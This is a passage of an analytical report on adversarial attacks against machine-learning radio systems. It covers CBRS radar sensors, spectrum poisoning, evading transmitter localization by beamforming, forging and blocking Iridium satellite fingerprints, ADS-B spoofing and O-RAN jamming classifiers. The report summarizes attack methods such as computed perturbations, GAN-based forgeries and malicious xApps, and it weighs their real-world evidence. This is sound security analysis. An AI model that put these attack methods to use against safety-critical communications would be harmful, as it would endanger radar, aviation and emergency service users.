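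The Alaska approval shows that the FCC was still expanding the sensor network in August 2026. Neither the current rules nor that approval mentions a plan to replace the sensors, although the rules already let an access system act when it receives information about a radar by other means.

The band's future is less certain. Broadband Breakfast's *CBRS Proponents Reiterate Opposition to Higher Power* (2026) reports that the FCC has asked whether to allow stronger transmissions, and that a 2025 budget law requiring the auction of 800 MHz of spectrum does not exempt CBRS. Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Advisor Wants More Study on CBRS Usage* reports that an adviser to the FCC's chairman said the agency was concentrating on other bands in the short term. Stronger base stations would make a failure to detect a radar more serious, because they would interfere with it from farther away.

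### What certification tests

NTIA's laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, tests each sensor design by feeding it artificial radar pulses, preferably through a cable so that the engineers know exactly how much power arrives. Sanders and colleagues define five families of pulses. One resembles the main naval radar of the time, and the other four represent designs the military might use in future. For each family, software picks the pulse width, repetition rate and other settings at random within published limits. The engineers normally send the sensor at least 100 bursts from each family, first in a clean signal and then with added noise, and the sensor must report each burst within five seconds.

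Requiring a sensor to pass ten rounds, five clean and five noisy, is a good way to catch a mediocre one. Suppose the pass mark is 99 detections out of 100 and a sensor detects only 97 per cent of bursts. It would pass a single round about one time in five, but its chance of passing all ten is less than one in ten million.

Random testing is likely to miss rare failures. If one possible signal in a million fooled the sensor, 1,000 random bursts would have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including one. Such a failure would seldom occur by chance in service, but an attacker could search for a signal that causes it.

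A learned detector could also pass the noise test and still fail against a perturbation of equal power. The engineers add random (Gaussian) noise at −109 dBm/MHz, 20 dB below the peak of the radar pulse. Sanders and colleagues consider this the worst case for interference testing because such noise is unrelated to the structure of any signal, but that reasoning does not extend to a perturbation computed for a particular neural network. A perturbation with a PSR of −20 dB at the pulse peak would be about as strong as the test noise, and Ma and colleagues' fingerprinting networks failed under much weaker ones.

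The 2017 plan also covers leakage from radars in the neighbouring band and radar signals strong enough to overload the receiver, but not deliberately deceptive signals. *Further Procedures for Laboratory Testing of Environmental Sensing Capability Sensor Devices* (Sanders, Sole and colleagues, 2018), a supplement, added more procedures, beginning with high-power radar pulses. The 2017 plan states that it may not be comprehensive and that NTIA may change it with experience, so the agency could add a test with adversarial samples if an operator proposed a learned detector.

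### When a sensor misses a radar

Suppose a ship switches on its air-traffic-control radar while base stations on shore are using the same frequencies. If the sensor misses the radar, the access system lets the base stations keep transmitting, and their interference may hide weak echoes from aircraft. The crew can report the interference, and the access system must act once it is informed that a military radar is in use. But someone has to notice the interference first, which is probably harder when it hides a few weak echoes than when it fills the screen with clutter.

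A 99 per cent detection rate can carry very different risks, depending on whether the misses are random or chosen by an attacker. Suppose that radars come within a sensor's range 1,000 times a year and the sensor fails to report 10 of these arrivals within the first minute. Ten of the 1,000 arrivals are critical, perhaps because aircraft are landing in fog. If the misses are random, the chance that they include at least one critical arrival is about 10 per cent, and the chance that they include all ten is less than one in a billion billion. An attacker who can choose when the sensor fails could make it miss exactly the ten critical arrivals, and the annual detection rate would still be 99 per cent.

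Random misses also tend to be short. A sensor that misses a radar in the first minute will nearly always detect it in the second, so the last base station leaves the frequency within seven minutes instead of six. If an attacker can make detection fail in 90 per cent of minutes, the sensor will take ten minutes on average to report the radar, and sometimes much longer, and the base stations can then take another five minutes to leave the frequency.

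Causing such misses by radio would be difficult. The main naval radar of 2017 sent pulses of about 0.9 microseconds roughly a thousand times a second, so it transmitted less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Its rotating antenna also pointed at any one sensor for only a few milliseconds per turn. The attacker's signal would have to coincide with these pulses or run continuously without looking suspicious. It would also have to get stronger as the ship approached, to keep up with the radar signal. A second sensor covering the same water would receive both signals through a different channel, and Kim and colleagues' simulations suggest that a perturbation designed for one receiver might not affect another.

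Jamming the sensor with plain noise would be easier, but it should not expose the radar to interference. A sensor that detects that it can no longer receive signals properly has to trigger protection, which clears the band. To keep the base stations transmitting, the attacker needs a sensor that appears to work normally and reports no radar. The sceptical argument that noise is a better attack than a computed perturbation is therefore weak for this harm. It would be stronger if noise could hide a radar without the sensor detecting the problem. The certification tests check for this only at the standard noise level, unless the operator requests a higher one.

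### When a sensor reports a radar that isn't there

A false detection forces commercial users off frequencies that no radar is using. Their base stations move to another channel if one is free and otherwise shut down.

Storms provide some evidence of how much disruption this could cause. In July 2026, Tropical Storm Bertha threatened to cut power to sensors along the coasts of the Florida Panhandle and Alabama. Under the fail-safe rule, offline sensors would have triggered protection in seven areas. Federated Wireless, which operates the sensors, estimated that this would affect about 60,000 base stations, roughly one in seven active CBRS radios, and could disconnect millions of customers. The FCC's *Federated Wireless, Inc. Expedited Request for Emergency Waiver* (2026) allowed the company to treat the areas as free of radar while the sensors were offline, on condition that it restored protection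 immediately if the government asked.

The company's figures are for an extreme case and come from a request for relief. A working sensor reports which channel the radar is using, so a single false detection would usually leave other channels open. But the problem is familiar. When the FCC granted a similar waiver to about 500 base stations in Hawaii for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026, it cited 18 earlier ones going back to September 2022.

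The waivers also show that clearing spectrum unnecessarily can be unsafe. Federated Wireless argued that customers would depend on these networks to keep track of dangers after the storm, and that others would use them while restoring water and electricity. The FCC granted the waivers, accepting some risk to radar to keep those services running. An attacker who caused a false detection during an emergency could cut off such services, so the number of disconnected base stations could understate the harm.

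An attacker can cause a false detection without exploiting a neural network's hidden weaknesses. A transmitter that sends convincing radar pulses should set off any sensor built to detect them, whether or not the sensor uses machine learning. Researchers call this primary user emulation. *When Machine Learning Meets Spectrum Sharing Security* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) treats it as one of two classical attacks on spectrum sensing. The other is falsified reporting, in which dishonest members of a group that pools its measurements send in false ones. Falsified reporting would be harder in CBRS, where approved operators run the sensors and the rules require secure links to the access systems. But secure links do not protect against a label that was wrong before the sensor sent it.

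Baduwal and Paudel note that the FCC sets no strict limit on false alarms, so operators have to decide how to balance them against missed radars. Operators could wait until several sensors agree before clearing the band. This would make it harder to fake a radar but easier to hide a real one, since an attacker might need to fool only one sensor. The better rule depends on which error would do more harm, and CBRS generally gives priority to the radar.

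### Simulated attacks on spectrum sensing

In *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, Shi, Erpek and colleagues (2019) simulated an attack on a transmitter that shares a channel with another user. Both the transmitter and the attacker have neural networks. At the start of each time slot, the transmitter listens briefly, and its neural network uses the last ten power readings to decide whether the channel is free. If it is, the transmitter sends data for the rest of the slot, and the receiver confirms a successful transmission with a short acknowledgement.

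The attacker takes its own power readings and listens for acknowledgements, which it doesn't need to decode. It uses these observations to train a second network to predict when a transmission would succeed. At those moments it sends a short burst during the listening period, so that the free channel appears busy. In the simulation, the transmitter's successful use of free slots fell from 98.96 per cent (95 of 96) to 3.13 per cent (about 3 of 96). The percentages are less precise than they look because there were so few free slots.

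*Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) compared spectrum poisoning during the listening period with ordinary jamming of the data. With the same energy, jamming left the transmitter with 41.67 per cent of its possible throughput, because the data period is much longer than the listening period and the attacker could not cover every slot. In another test, the attacker interfered only while the transmitter was collecting data to retrain its network. Throughput after retraining was 87.27 per cent, even though the attacker had stopped transmitting.

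As a defence, the transmitter deliberately made a few wrong decisions to spoil the attacker's training data, which restored throughput to 76.04 per cent. These can include transmitting on a channel that the network has labelled busy. In a band shared with naval radar, that would mean deliberately interfering with the radar, which the sharing scheme is meant to protect.

Unlike the adversarial samples in the earlier sections, the bursts in these attacks are ordinary interference with no specially computed shape. The attacker uses a neural network to decide when to transmit them. A detector with a simple power threshold would probably make the same mistake, so the results show a weakness in brief, predictable listening more than in neural networks.

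Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning for 5G Communications Security*, applied the idea to CBRS. They simulated a sensor whose neural network took 200 power readings and decided whether a radar was present. Without an attack, the network recognised every free channel but missed 5.6 per cent of the radar transmissions, more than five times the share that certification allows. The attacker again learned to predict successful transmissions. In one example, the attacker could jam either the data period or a short period one-ninth as long. Jamming the data in a fifth of the slots reduced throughput by about 19 per cent, while the same energy aimed at the short periods reduced it to zero.

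The simulation resembles CBRS only loosely. Its base station is told in every slot whether the channel is free, whereas a real sensor has up to a minute to report a radar and the access system has five more minutes to respond. An attacker near a base station would also have to reach a separate sensor on the coast. Even if the attack worked, it would make free channels look busy, so the commercial network would lose capacity but the radar would remain protected. The simulation therefore provides evidence about false detections, but little about how easily someone could hide a radar.

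The 2021 paper also describes a simulated attack on device authentication. A 5G base station used a neural network to recognise a particular phone from its I/Q samples before giving it access to a reserved share of the network. The attacker trained two networks against each other. One generated imitations of the phone's signal, and the other tried to distinguish them from the real signal. The base station accepted 60.6 per cent of the imitations when the phone's SNR was −3 dB, 66.6 per cent at 0 dB and 90 per cent at 3 dB.

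These rates are limited evidence about radio fingerprinting because the base station's network had learned to distinguish the phone's signals from randomly generated ones, not from those of other phones. It made no errors on that task, but it might have accepted a different phone of the same type without any special effort. The fingerprinting networks that Ma and colleagues attacked had the harder task of telling similar transmitters apart. CBRS does not depend on fingerprints, since its rules require access systems to register base stations and check their certification numbers.

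### Hiding an unauthorised transmitter

Registration doesn't help against someone who transmits without permission, so a regulator has to find the transmitter. One inexpensive method is to collect signal strength measurements from many small sensors, some owned by volunteers, and use a neural network to estimate where the signal comes from. The network relies on signals weakening with distance.

An attacker can exploit this with an array of antennas, which sends more power in some directions than in others. In open space, the power P that reaches a sensor is roughly

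P = g / d²

where d is the distance from the transmitter and g depends on how much power the array sends in that direction. Suppose one sensor is 10 metres away and another is 40. If the array sends equally in both directions, the nearer sensor measures 16 times as much power. If it sends 16 times less towards the nearer sensor, both measure the same, and the transmitter appears to be equally far from each. The sensors work correctly, and nobody has tampered with their data.

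In *A Beamforming Attack on Deep Learning-Based Spectrum Violator Localization*, Ezemaduka and Abouzeid simulated this attack in 2025. Their software repeatedly adjusts the antenna settings in the direction that most increases the network's error. It applies a penalty if the signal becomes too weak at the transmitter's intended receiver, and scales the settings back if they exceed the power limit. This is close to projected gradient descent, except that it adjusts antenna settings instead of the classifier's input values. The simulated array can therefore transmit every resulting pattern, which avoids one of the main weaknesses of direct-access attacks.

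The attack made the position error up to 5 times as large with 16 antenna elements, and up to 10 times as large or slightly more with 128. Adding sensors weakened the attack but did not stop it. Even with a sensor in every square metre, an array of eight elements increased the error up to threefold.

If the intended receiver needs a very strong signal, the attacker's array must direct most of its power there and has less freedom to mislead the sensors. In some of these runs, the false position lay in the direction of the receiver, so an inspector following it might have found the other end of the illegal link. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid suggest adding a term to the calculation that keeps the false position away from both the transmitter and the receiver.

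Several assumptions favour the attacker. The attacker knows the network's weights and the position of every sensor. The simulation contains a single transmitter in an area 100 metres square, and signals weaken smoothly with distance, without reflections from walls or vehicles. Ezemaduka and Abouzeid also count only the runs in which the calculation converged on a solution, which excludes failed attempts. They leave networks unknown to the attacker, several cooperating transmitters and more realistic channels to future work.

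The defender has some unrealistic advantages too. The standard setting puts a sensor in one of every ten one-metre squares, which is about 1,000 sensors in an area not much larger than a football pitch. A real city would have far fewer in an area that size. The attack generally worked better when sensors were sparser, but the simulation doesn't show whether that benefit to the attacker would outweigh having poorer knowledge of real channels.

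It is also unclear how much of the error comes from the neural network. Any method that estimates position from signal strength alone can go wrong when a transmitter uses a directional antenna, and the experiment doesn't compare the results with those from a conventional locating method or an ordinary beam aimed only at the receiver. If a conventional method failed just as badly, replacing the network would not solve the problem. Measuring the direction the signal comes from, or driving a receiver around the area, would probably help more, since the attacker computes the beam for sensors in known, fixed places.

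The consequences depend on the original error. If the network is normally accurate to 2 metres, a fivefold increase in error still puts an inspector within 10 metres of the transmitter, close enough to finish the search with a handheld receiver. If it is normally accurate to 50 metres, the error grows to 250 metres, which could send the inspector to another street. The unlicensed station would then stay on the air longer, and the inspector might visit an innocent neighbour. Confirming the source on site before acting can prevent action against the neighbour but not the delay.

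### Official positions and known incidents

The rules for CBRS sensors specify what a sensor must achieve but not how. They do not mention machine learning, and neither the rules nor the 2017 test plan requires a sensor to withstand adversarial samples. NIST has shown more interest in learned detectors, and Caromi and colleagues offer their tools partly as a basis for standardising such technology. Their stated benchmark is the existing detection requirement, which does not cover deliberate deception.

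Outside CBRS, the ITU's 2024 text and South Korea's pilot system treat AI in spectrum monitoring mainly as a practical tool, while the FCC's advisory council has warned about attacks on AI only in general terms. Neither discussion specifically addresses deliberate deception of a spectrum sensor.

Neither the FCC's orders nor the research papers report a real attack on a learned spectrum sensor or on a network that locates transmitters. The large disruptions the FCC has dealt with came from storms, and the papers' attacks were simulated. The lack of reported incidents is only slightly reassuring, because a successful attack could be hard to recognise. A missed radar produces no alert to investigate, the rules restrict what operators may store about military radars, and the Navy may prefer not to publicise interference. A false detection would attract more attention because customers would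 lose service, but it could look like an ordinary false alarm in the operator's records.

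## Consequences for satellite, aviation and cellular communications

CBRS software acts on a sensor's report without human approval. Satellite operators, air traffic controllers and mobile networks depend much less on AI-based radio identification, and most of the systems that researchers have attacked in these sectors are prototypes. Harm to people in all three sectors is therefore still inferred rather than observed.

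### Why fingerprinting appeals for old satellites

Many older satellites send messages without cryptographic protection, and upgrading or replacing them is extremely expensive. Anyone with a software-defined radio, which can produce almost any waveform, can send a nearby ground station a message in the same format. Fingerprinting lets the ground station check the sender without any change to the satellite, because a forger's radio should distort the signal differently from the satellite's transmitter. But the signal arrives weak and distorted after passing through the atmosphere, and this hides much of the detail a fingerprint depends on.

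In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) tested how well this check withstands an attacker. They mention that the European Space Agency has funded work on satellite fingerprinting and that DARPA, the US military research agency, awarded a contract for radio fingerprinting in 2021, but they don't name an operator that relies on the technique.

Their target was SatIQ, which the same group had built for Iridium, a constellation of 66 satellites that carries calls and data. Each satellite has 48 transmitters, for a total of 3,168. SatIQ measures the distance between fingerprints, whereas the networks that Ma and colleagues attacked output a device number. Its neural network condenses a message's header into a fingerprint, which is compared with that of a stored example from the claimed transmitter. If the distance is below a threshold, the ground station accepts the message. An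 attacker can therefore try to increase the distance for genuine messages, so that the station rejects them, or reduce it for forged ones.

The data consisted of 1.7 million Iridium messages recorded over 40 days. To add realistic distortion, the researchers sent signals by cable from one software-defined radio to another through a channel emulator, which imitated either open countryside with a clear view of the satellite or a dense city without one. A third setting used only the cable. They broadcast nothing, partly to avoid breaking radio regulations. Nobody attacked a working Iridium link, so the abstract's description of the evaluation as "in the real world" is fair only for the recordings and the radios.

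### Blocking genuine satellite messages

Smailes and colleagues set SatIQ's threshold so that it accepted 95 per cent of genuine messages. They then computed a single interference signal from up to 100 recorded messages and added it to messages not used to compute it. SatIQ rejected half of these when the interference was 30 to 40 dB weaker than the satellite's signal. Gaussian noise had to be much stronger, only 2.7 dB below the satellite's signal, to have the same effect. Even at −30 dB, the computed interference therefore needed about 500 times less power than noise. Neither an unknown phase nor the choice of channel made much difference.

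This result fits earlier evidence from LoRa fingerprinting networks, which failed at similar power levels. According to earlier work that Smailes and colleagues cite, Iridium's ordinary decoder loses half its messages only when noise reaches about −3 dB, so interference at −30 dB should hardly affect it. An operator who discards every message that fails the fingerprint check would therefore let an attacker block messages that the decoder alone would have delivered. Smailes and colleagues suggest operators could instead use fingerprints for monitoring and investigating attacks afterwards.

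The saving in power matters less than it seems, because a satellite's signal is already faint when it reaches the ground. Iridium satellites orbit at about 780 kilometres. A transmitter one kilometre from the ground station is 780 times closer than a satellite directly overhead, so it needs roughly 600,000 times less power for its signal to arrive equally strong, assuming similar antennas. An attacker that close could easily transmit enough plain noise to interfere, so concealment is again the main advantage of computed interference. However, some of the computed signals contained strong bursts, which an operator might detect by tracking the signal-to-noise ratio over time.

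The attacker in this test knew SatIQ's weights, which are public, and could time the interference to match the message header. Based on other research, Smailes and colleagues expect a surrogate model to work as well, but they did not use one in the jamming test.

### Forging messages and corrupting the reference

Forgery is harder than blocking because the attacker's transmitter leaves a fingerprint. Smailes and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other, as in the 5G authentication attack described earlier. One altered recorded messages before transmission to cancel the distortions the attacker's radio would add, while the other was trained to distinguish the results from genuine messages.

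The measure of success was SatIQ's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it wrongly rejects genuine messages as often as it wrongly accepts forged ones. A rate of zero is perfect, and 50 per cent is no better than chance.

| Channel | Recorded message replayed unchanged | Recorded message altered before replay |
|---|---|---|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Countryside, clear view | 26.4% | 39.8% |
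| Dense city, no clear view | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The alteration helped the attacker substantially in only one of the three settings. In the simulated city, fading outweighed the correction. But SatIQ also did poorly against unaltered replays. A station that accepts 95 per cent of genuine messages has to use a looser threshold than the one used for these figures, so it would accept more than a quarter of unaltered replays in every setting. With a clear view of the satellite, it would accept at least 40 per cent of altered ones. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance, an attacker who sent five forgeries would have a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

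The altered messages worked almost as well when sent from other radios of the same model. A simpler method, which computed the correction without a second neural network, succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time until the correction was strong enough to replace the original signal. Earlier researchers had used laboratory waveform generators to copy fingerprints outright. Smailes and colleagues left these out because most attackers could not afford one, though a government probably could.

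Another attack targets the stored examples. A fingerprinting system may replace an example when an accepted message differs noticeably from it. An attacker who can feed in a series of messages, each slightly different from the last, can shift the example towards another transmitter. Unlike a backdoor, this attack does not alter the neural network's training. The station eventually accepts the attacker's transmitter and rejects the satellite, which a careful operator would probably notice. A subtler version makes the station accept both, but it failed when the acceptance threshold was below about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

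Of the three attacks, this one has the least evidence that it would work in practice. The attacker needs the network's weights, the stored examples and some way to insert messages. Smailes and colleagues calculated the series in software and left open whether an ordinary software-defined radio could transmit it accurately enough. Updating the examples by hand, or choosing randomly among recent messages, would also make the attack much harder.

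### A detector from the attack model

The neural network trained to spot forgeries could also serve as a detector. Smailes and colleagues tested it on replayed messages and found an equal error rate of 0.37 per cent with the radios used in training and 0.42 per cent with other radios of the same model. Training it requires genuine messages from only one transmitter, whereas training SatIQ requires many transmitters, so the owner of a single satellite could train such a detector.

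The detector did much worse on replays from a type of radio it had never encountered. Its equal error rate was 19.4 per cent when it compared each message with one stored example and 15.9 per cent with 16 examples. SatIQ's rates on the same recordings were 18.8 and 7.7 per cent. The claim that the detector works on unseen transmitters is therefore well supported only for familiar models of radio.

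Even at an error rate of 0.42 per cent, a station receiving about 42,500 messages a day, as in the Iridium recordings, would wrongly reject nearly 180 genuine ones. At 15.9 per cent, it would reject nearly 6,800. Smailes and colleagues recommend training on a wider range of radios, which would probably help. They did not report how the detector performs against an attacker who trains a new forgery network to defeat it.

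The satellite experiments show a fingerprinting system failing on real recordings, but not the loss of an actual service. Any harm to people is an inference from these results. Ships and aircraft use Iridium for distress and safety messages, so a receiver that acts on fingerprints could delay a rescue by discarding genuine messages, or pass on a false warning by accepting a forged one. A receiver with neither fingerprinting nor a cryptographic check would accept the forgery anyway, so the new danger comes mainly from rejecting genuine messages or trusting a fingerprint too much.

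### Recognising jamming of air-traffic communications

A receiver that identifies the type of jamming it faces can respond accordingly. For example, it can filter out a single interfering tone, but may have to change frequency if noise covers the whole channel. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Learning for Air Transportation Communication Jamming*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the type of jamming and then attacked the network.

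The researchers simulated seven types of jamming at 20 strengths, with 1,000 examples of each combination. When the jamming was 6 dB stronger than the noise, the network identified the type correctly about 95 per cent of the time. An established attack reduced this to 67 per cent, and the researchers' own method lowered it by roughly another five percentage points. The attack often made the network mistake one type for another that calls for a different response. For example, the network labelled narrowband BPSK jamming as frequency-modulated noise about 58 per cent of the time.

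These attacks used full knowledge of the network and changed its input directly. The perturbation could also be fairly large, up to roughly a tenth of the waveform's peak. On the air, the jammer would have the same advantages as a sender that alters its own signal, and the same uncertainty about the receiver. Liu and colleagues did not simulate that uncertainty.

Retraining the network on adversarial samples raised its accuracy under the established attack from 67 to 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues then copied part of the retrained network into a network for signals with a different Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by an aircraft's motion. At a shift of 10 kHz, accuracy under one of their attacks rose from 75.6 to 85.3 per cent, while accuracy without an attack fell from 96.1 to 92.9 per cent.

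A 10 kHz shift is hard to reconcile with air-traffic voice radio, which uses frequencies of 118 to 137 MHz. At those frequencies, an airliner flying at 900 km/h causes a Doppler shift of only about 100 Hz. A 10 kHz shift at the same speed would require a carrier near 12 GHz. The simulated signals are generic types of jamming, with little that is specific to communication between a tower and an aircraft.

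Liu and colleagues warn that a wrong label could lead a receiver to choose the wrong countermeasure and so cause an accident. Their results support only the claim that the label can be wrong, because the simulation has no receiver that responds to the label and no conversation that the jamming interrupts. The jammer is also harmful on its own, so the adversarial sample adds harm only if the link stays jammed when a correct response would have restored it.

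### Fingerprinting aircraft position broadcasts

Aircraft broadcast their identity, position and speed through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Controllers use the broadcasts to track traffic, and other aircraft can receive them. The messages are not encrypted or authenticated. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), an attacker can create fake aircraft that clutter a display and hide real conflicts, or transmit under another aircraft's identity.

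Adding cryptography would be difficult because aircraft and ground stations around the world share the same message format. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes one proposal for short digital signatures and notes that it would require significant changes to existing aircraft and traffic management systems. Fingerprinting is attractive here, as it is for old satellites, because a ground station can add it without modifying the transmitter.

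*Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) presented SODA, a two-stage system. One neural network detects messages sent from the ground, and another checks whether the signal matches the aircraft named in the message. The second check is meant to catch an aircraft that transmits another aircraft's identity. Earlier methods used message timing, but timing mainly distinguishes types of transponder, so an impostor with equipment from the same manufacturer might pass.

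Recordings of real aircraft are fairly easy to collect. For *Zero-Bias Deep Learning for Accurate Identification of Internet of Things (IoT) Devices* (2020), researchers placed a receiver at Daytona Beach airport for 24 hours and gathered more than 30,000 messages from over 140 aircraft. One day of data from one airport is useful for testing whether a network can tell transmitters apart, but not for testing whether the fingerprints last through months of wear or still match when another airport's receiver records them.

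In *Hacking the Waveform*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) attacked a neural network that identified 500 aircraft, another that identified 500 Wi-Fi devices and a third that classified modulations. The attacker could either add interference to an aircraft's message or transmit a message shaped to resemble another aircraft's. In both cases, the receiver still had to be able to decode the message. An attacker with full knowledge of the networks could reduce accuracy to as little as a third of its original level. This was the largest reduction across the three tasks, so it isn't necessarily typical of the results for aircraft.

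The paper's 97 per cent success rate for attacks without access to the target's weights comes from tests on five radios in a laboratory, not on aircraft. The attacking network learned from the scores that the target gave to each attempt. Restuccia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could learn from acknowledgements instead, but ADS-B has none, so an attacker on the ground would need another way to find out whether a forged message had passed the check.

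Another test with the five radios shows how much the channel can protect a fingerprinting system. The classifier identified the legitimate radios 59 per cent of the time. When the attacker's radios sent their own signals, the classifier mistook them for the radios they were imitating 20 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance with five devices. Replaying recordings of the legitimate radios raised this to 30 per cent, still far below the rate in the replay study described earlier. That study may not have retransmitted its recordings.

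In this work, researchers have demonstrated classifier errors, sometimes using recordings of real aircraft, but they have not shown an adversarial sample putting a false aircraft on a controller's display. If an attacker defeated a fingerprint check, the ground station would accept a forged message, just as it would have without the check. Wrongly rejecting a real aircraft could be worse if the software then removed it from the display. A warning beside the aircraft's symbol would be safer, because the controller could still keep other traffic away from it.

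### What controllers and pilots still have

Controllers can check an aircraft's broadcast position with other equipment. Primary radar detects radio waves reflected by the aircraft and works without its cooperation, but does not cover every area. Secondary radar sends a signal to the aircraft's transponder and measures the direction and delay of the reply. Multilateration calculates where a transmission came from by comparing the times at which it reaches several ground receivers.

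Suppose two receivers are 30 kilometres apart and an attacker transmits from beside one of them, claiming to be an aircraft equally far from both. A genuine signal would reach both receivers at the same time, but the attacker's signal reaches the farther one about 100 microseconds after the nearer one. This delay reveals the false position regardless of the signal's fingerprint. Such checks depend on where the receivers are. According to the 2026 survey, few public trials have measured how well ADS-B defences work in dense urban traffic.

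An attacker can try to delete messages from real aircraft instead of inventing false aircraft. *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (2025) describes deletion alone as easy to notice, because it leaves gaps in an aircraft's track. An attacker who replaces the missing messages with false ones is harder to detect.

Pilots can look outside in clear weather, ask the controller about a suspicious target and use their collision-avoidance system, TCAS. TCAS interrogates nearby transponders directly, so it doesn't have to rely on a broadcast position. But *Advances in UAV Avionics Systems Architecture, Classification and Integration* (2025) describes false replies that TCAS accepts as coming from a real aircraft and begins to track. A pilot who trusted a resulting warning might make an unnecessary manoeuvre.

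If jamming blocks voice communication, the crew can try another frequency or a second radio, or ask another aircraft to relay a message. They can set their transponder to the radio-failure code, and a tower can signal to them with coloured lights. Published procedures tell the crew which route and altitude to follow, so controllers can predict the aircraft's path and clear other traffic from it. These measures keep a jammed radio from leading directly to a collision, but they add work and delay. An injury becomes more plausible if the attack comes in bad weather or busy airspace, or if the same attacker also disrupts surveillance.

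### Interference classifiers in open mobile networks

The cellular experiments go further than those on satellites and aviation because some of them measured what happened to a working radio link. They concern the Open Radio Access Network (O-RAN), a design that divides a base station into parts that different companies can supply. Its controllers run third-party programs called xApps, which make decisions within 10 milliseconds to one second, and rApps, which take longer.

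One such xApp checks for jamming using either spectrograms or performance figures, such as data rates and errors, which it reads from a database in the controller. If it detects interference, the base station can switch to a modulation and coding scheme that carries fewer bits per symbol or adds more redundancy, which lowers the data rate but tolerates more interference.

All the attacks begin inside the controller, where a malicious xApp alters the stored data before the legitimate xApp reads it. This makes them direct-access attacks, even in the experiments with a real jammer.

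The first study, *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN* (Sapavath, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used a laboratory controller and a simulated 5G network. A small PGD perturbation reduced the classifier's accuracy on the simulated signals from 99.9 per cent to zero. The classifier often mistook the received signal for a chirp, which sweeps across frequencies, and the base station responded with the wrong countermeasure. Average capacity fell and bit losses rose, but both results came from the simulation.

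Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, repeated the attack in a laboratory with a real base station, a test device and a jammer. Their attacker had complete knowledge of the classifiers. The attack cut accuracy from 98 per cent to zero for the classifier that reads spectrograms and from 97.9 to 3.7 per cent for the one that reads performance figures. To measure the effect on the link, they sent data for 90 seconds with the jammer off and 90 seconds with it on. When the classifier was fooled, the device's data rate fell and its block error rate, the share of data blocks that arrive damaged, rose. The paper plots both changes but gives no single figure for the loss.

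FGSM harmed the link slightly more than PGD, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. PGD took longer to compute, so it sometimes altered the data too late. Speed mattered even more in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025), where the attacker could only observe the classifier's inputs and labels and trained surrogates on them. Computing a new perturbation took 1.4 seconds with one surrogate and 4 seconds with another, too slow for a controller that decides within a second. The slower attack would have missed 87.5 per cent of the spectrograms.

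A universal perturbation avoided the delay, but it had to be strong. With the best surrogate, the target's accuracy was still 98.8 per cent at a perturbation limit of 0.1 and fell to 37.3 per cent only at 0.5. If pixels range from 0 to 1, as is common, the higher limit lets each one change by half that range. In the live test, the universal perturbation again reduced data rates and increased block errors, and did so more consistently than perturbations computed one at a time.

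Both live tests probably overstate what a commercial network would lose, because the base station adapted its scheme to conditions only when the classifier reported a jammer and otherwise used a fixed, fast scheme. Ordinary base stations adapt all the time. *Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as standard behaviour and presents an xApp that improves on it by tracking the average block error rate and capping the speed of the scheme when it detects jamming. In laboratory tests, the xApp reduced the expected number of retransmissions by about 67 per cent. An attacker who disabled it would therefore roughly triple the retransmissions during jamming, which would return the link to its ordinary behaviour rather than shut it down.

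The program also responds to damage the jammer has caused, so changing the appearance of the interference would not be enough to deceive it, but a malicious xApp could still falsify the error figures. Rahman, Hossen and Stephenson (2025), in *SAJD*, instead built a learned jamming detector that retrains itself as conditions change. It adapted better to unfamiliar interference than a detector with fixed training, but automatic retraining could also let an attacker influence what the detector learns.

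The severity of these attacks depends on whether a malicious program can get into the controller. O-RAN specifications require signed software, certificates and limits on each program's access. Gajjar and colleagues argue that these checks can miss hidden code or leave permissions too broad, and that most controllers don't monitor programs after installation. They also cite work in which approved xApps directly manipulated the network's scheduling. An attacker with that much control may have little need for adversarial samples, except to make the damage look like an ordinary misjudgement.

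### Turning off cells at the busiest time

Gajjar and colleagues' second target, an rApp that saves electricity by switching off cells when demand is low, affected the network more directly. Its neural network takes each cell's load as input and does not identify radio signals, but the attack works the same way. The site has coverage cells, which keep the whole area connected, and capacity cells, which add speed at busy times.

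With the most effective surrogate, the attack produced the wrong decision the attacker had chosen 68.8 per cent of the time, and a wrong decision of any kind 90 per cent of the time. In an emulated network, it switched off two of six capacity cells during peak hours. Their users kept coverage by moving to a cell that was already serving other people, but the data rate dropped sharply.

### What the cellular standards allow

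An industry alliance writes the O-RAN specifications, but the main cellular standards come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards organisations that has introduced learned functions gradually. Its Release 18 supports models that save energy, balance load between cells and help hand phones over between them. Release 19 extends this support to the radio link, where models can predict the best antenna beam, forecast changes in the channel and estimate a phone's position. The standards mostly specify how equipment exchanges the necessary data and manages the models, and leave the design of the models to manufacturers.

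These functions are exposed to bad data, but they don't include the identification tasks that most radio attacks target. A base station assigns a phone's modulation, so it doesn't need to infer it from the signal. The network authenticates a subscriber with a secret key on the SIM, not a radio fingerprint. An operator could add a jamming classifier or a fingerprint check, but an ordinary 5G connection works without either.

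### Emergency calls and public-safety users

The O-RAN attack experiments measured bulk data from test devices or an emulator, not emergency calls, so any effect on callers is an inference. A voice call needs only a few tens of kilobits a second, so it may still work after a loss of speed that ruins a video stream. Networks can also give emergency calls priority when a cell is crowded. Switching off capacity cells would therefore be more likely to slow service for ordinary users than to block emergency calls.

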